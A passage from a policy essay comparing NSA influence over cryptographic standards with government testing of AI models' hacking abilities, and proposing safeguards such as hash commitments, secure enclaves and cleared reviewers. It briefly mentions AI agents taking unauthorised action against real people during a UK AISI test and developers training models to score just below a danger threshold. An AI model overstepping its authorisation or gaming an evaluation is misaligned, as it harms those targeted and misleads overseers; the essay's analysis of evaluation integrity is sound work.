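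Under the June order, the developer and the government choose the early users of a covered model together. This could give the NSA some influence over how soon defenders get a tool that makes the agency's own secrets less useful. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) identifies the underlying problem for intelligence agencies: if everyone finds flaws faster, fewer stay secret.

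It is hard to predict which way this interest would bias a test. A high score would make a model a covered frontier model and could give the NSA access to it 30 days before anyone else. A low score would keep attention away from a capability that the agency wanted to use quietly. The NSA's defensive staff would want banks and power companies to have the model as soon as possible. Critics of DES, by contrast, knew that the NSA would prefer a shorter key and could allow for that.

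The NSA's December 2026 warning about cryptography suggests that the agency can put defense ahead of spying, since urging people to replace vulnerable cryptography makes future spying harder. But Anthropic and OpenAI already knew about the weaknesses, so the NSA could not have counted on keeping them secret. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what the agency would do with a weakness that only it had discovered.

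### A standard and a score

A back door in a standard gives its owner continuing access to every product that uses the standard. A false test score, by contrast, can only mislead the people who act on it, such as an official deciding whether to delay a model or a company deciding whether to install one.

Scores also go out of date quickly. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. In July UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had overtaken it, getting six steps further on average in their simulated network attack. An error in either result would probably have mattered for only a few months, whereas the short DES key mattered for more than twenty years.

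However, a decision that takes 30 days will be finished long before a historian or a court can examine the records. Most of the cryptographic secrets took more than a decade to come out, but users could still benefit from learning them because they were still using the standards. If the truth about a model's test comes out in 2040, it will do little for a company that lost a customer in 2026 or a hospital that was attacked using the model.

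The comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG is therefore weaker than it first looks. The NSA could gain much more from corrupting a standard than from corrupting an AI evaluation score, so it would have more reason to take the risk. But outsiders would find it harder to catch the agency tampering with a score.

### Reasons for secrecy

An AI tester has better reasons for secrecy than the NSA had for hiding the origin of Q. The first is that models tend to learn the test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. It also cites research showing that the more leaked questions a model trains on, the more its score overstates its ability, and that larger models gain more from the leak. This can happen without any cheating, because developers collect training text from across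 the internet and the questions may be in it.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, shows both the value of private test questions and the distrust they can cause. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of which were non-public, put it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap, and said that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

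DeepSeek V4 could have scored lower on the institute's private tasks because it had learned the public questions, or because the institute had chosen tasks that suited American models. Readers cannot tell which without seeing the tasks. The institute also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which counts against the idea that it was only looking for bad news about China. But the institute's duty to promote American AI makes its use of private tasks harder to accept.

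Security is the other good reason for secrecy. A hacking test may contain working attacks on software that people still use, and a detailed report of a model's answers could show readers how to carry out attacks. This justifies withholding the questions and answers, but it is a poor reason to withhold everything, because testers can describe how they score a model without revealing an attack. The joint report on Kimi K3 explained its tests and gave overall scores for hacking without including instructions for an attack.

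Whether to keep the threshold secret is a closer call. If developers knew it, they could try to train a model to score just below it while keeping most of its dangerous abilities. But if it is secret, the public can't know whether two companies faced the same one. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of aggregate results and internationally coordinated independent audits. Aggregate results would let outsiders look for unequal treatment without seeing the questions, if the agencies also said which models they had classed as covered.

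### What other evaluators can check

Other testers can evaluate many of the same models, and Britain's AI Security Institute is the best equipped of those outside the US government. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. UK AISI uses its own set of narrow hacking tasks, at four levels of difficulty, as well as simulated networks, so it can give a second opinion without using American test questions.

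*Import AI 465* (Clark 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports the British finding that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in hacking ability with the best closed models during 2026. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the American institute had described a widening gap between American and Chinese models. Both findings can be true, because the tests covered different skills and the British study included the newer GLM-5.2. But a policymaker who read only the American report would have worried less about Chinese models than the British results justified.

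The British institute, UK AISI, is not fully independent of the intelligence world either. Transformer reports that the institute's interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA. GCHQ and the NSA work closely together, so a British check on an NSA result would carry more weight with an American company than with the Chinese government. The institute has been open about its own failures, though, disclosing that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests.

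METR, a non-profit research group in California, offers a check from outside government. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own, and it publishes its methods. But it relies on developers for access to unreleased models, and hacking is only a small part of its work. Unlike the two government institutes, outsiders who test the public version of a model also face safeguards that block many dangerous requests.

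Even a well-equipped outsider would need a lot of questions to catch a modest distortion. Suppose that the NSA and an outside group each give a model 41 tasks of equal difficulty, the number of tasks in ExploitBench, and that the model can solve half of all such tasks. Because of chance alone, the two scores can be expected to differ, 95 per cent of the time, by anything up to

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.22,

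or 22 percentage points. A tester could shift the score by ten points and nobody would be able to distinguish it from luck. To bring the margin down to ten points, each group would need about 190 tasks.

For now the calculation makes no practical difference, because the NSA has not published any scores for others to compare with their own. The British institute or METR can show that a model is dangerous, but they would need to know what the NSA concluded to show that the NSA misjudged it.

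### NIST's safeguards applied to AI tests

After 2013, NIST began requiring that contributions to proposed standards be made in writing. The AI institute could apply the same rule to its testing guidelines and publish whatever the NSA sends. The rule would do little unless it also covered advice the NSA gives before a draft appears, which NIST's cryptographic reforms did not clearly cover.

The agencies should keep a record of classified tests, even though the record would be classified too. Much of what the public now knows about DES and Dual_EC_DRBG comes from Johnson's secret history and NIST's internal emails. Nobody kept a record of how the curve seeds were made, and this was still unknown when the man who supplied them died. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees could also ask to see the record of an AI test while it still mattered.

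The NSA could make such a record harder to alter by publishing a hash of the questions and scoring rules before it tests a model. Years later, when it declassified the material, anyone could hash it again and confirm that nothing had changed. The threshold would need a separate hash so that the agency could reveal it earlier. If the threshold is a whole percentage, there are only 101 possibilities, and anyone could hash them all and find the match. The NSA would therefore have to add a long random number r, publish

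hash(threshold, r),

and keep r secret until it disclosed the threshold. This would prevent officials from moving the threshold after seeing a favoured company's score. It would not show that the threshold was sensible in the first place.

The practice of naming contributors carries over easily to unclassified reports. The Kimi K3 report identifies Carnegie Mellon University as the developer of ExploitBench. The institute could also state whether an intelligence agency supplied any questions or asked for any results to be left out. Readers of SP 800-90 would have known where P and Q came from if it had included a similar statement. US law prevents NIST from naming some NSA employees, but readers mainly need to know which agency was involved.

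In-house expertise matters at least as much in AI as in cryptography, and it costs more. NIST's dozen or so cryptographers can leave much of the analysis of a new cipher to outsiders. The AI institute has to run its own tests on unreleased models, which requires computers, secure rooms and staff with clearances. Transformer reports that the institute's roughly $15 million in funding for 2026 consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. More money would let the institute question the NSA's technical judgements more effectively, but it couldn't force the NSA to take its objections into account. Expertise didn't help NIST's staff when their director overruled them on digital signatures.

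### Cleared reviewers

Outside review works for published evaluation methods as it does for ciphers. Secret questions need reviewers with security clearances, such as those at the defence research centres that Liu proposes. The cryptographic record is somewhat encouraging about such reviews. The Senate committee that investigated DES in 1978 was right that nobody had tampered with the tables. The experts whom the government allowed to examine Clipper's secret cipher found no trap door, and none has come to light since the government declassified it.

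But the public could not confirm either finding at the time, and many people did not believe them. The Clipper review was also too narrow. The experts vouched for the cipher, but the flaw Blaze found was in the access field. Reviewers of an AI benchmark should be able to examine the questions, the threshold and the list of models tested, not only what an agency chooses to show them.

It would also help if the reviewers could publish a short unclassified statement of whether they agreed with the agency's decision, without having to give reasons. In 2004 the NSA stopped Don Johnson from publicly discussing another way to generate Q, and even a bare public statement that he disagreed would have been a useful warning. Reviewers who depend on the Defense Department for work may be reluctant to make such a statement.

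### Published methods with secret questions

Evaluators can get much of the benefit of openness without publishing their questions. In July 2026 NIST started a separate programme, AI Technology Evaluation, in which outside organisations supply hidden test data and developers volunteer their models (NIST, 2026). NIST publishes each model's name and scores along with the task, the metric and the uncertainty. The programme began with only three tests and results from one model, and it is not designed for classified data. But it correctly separates what has to stay hidden from what readers need to know.

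A developer may still fear that a tester will copy its model, and the tester may fear that the developer will record the test questions. Trask and colleagues tried to solve both problems with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory. Each chip has a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a hash of the software it is running. The tester and the developer each check that the hash matches the software they agreed to. After both checks, the tester sends in the questions and the developer sends in the model. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

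In November 2026, Trask and colleagues described a pilot in which AVERI, a non-profit, used private safety questions to test a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on Google's cloud service. They believe this was the first time anyone had tested a proprietary model of this class against another organisation's private benchmark in this way. The pilot fell short of the full design because some of Google's code was too difficult to open for inspection and Google's own services helped to verify the enclave. Half of the researchers work for Google. The team found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, and has not yet shown that the method works for the largest models, which need many chips.

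An enclave can also prove a result to the public. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that issues a signed statement of the score a specific model received on a specific benchmark. Anyone can rebuild and inspect the software that ran the test. Using enclaves roughly doubled the cost in the paper's trials.

This would prevent the NSA from reporting a score the model did not get, but not from choosing misleading questions. It also relies on the chip manufacturer and the cloud company not colluding. In the Google pilot, the chipmakers and the cloud provider were all American, which may not reassure a foreign government, given the NSA's reported $10 million contract with RSA Security. American developers have more reason to accept the arrangement, since they mostly need to know that the NSA won't keep their models. According to ExecutiveGov, the institute is already working with OpenMined,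 which wrote the pilot's software, on evaluations where the parties cannot share data or benchmarks, including for national security reasons.

### Open competition

NIST's most successful safeguard in cryptography was open competition, because it gave designers an incentive to break one another's ciphers. NIST could hold a similar contest for testing methods, in which entrants publish their scoring rules and sample questions and try to fool one another's tests. A test that a model could learn to pass without having the relevant skill would be like a broken cipher. The winning method would still need new, secret questions each time it was used.

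Competition among the AI companies would be less useful. Each company has an interest in discrediting questions that make its own model look bad, and all of them would benefit from a threshold that none of their models reaches. A better substitute is to have several testers write their own secret questions and apply them to the same model under published rules. The members of the international network of testing bodies, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss best practice, could do this for many models without seeing the NSA's questions. If five of them found a model dangerous and the NSA did not class it as covered, officials would at least have to explain the difference.

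A competition cannot settle how much hacking ability should delay a model's release, though. Cryptographers could agree that a cipher was broken when someone recovered the key. There is no similar test for where to set this threshold, and people who agree on a model's score may still disagree about whether it warrants a delay.
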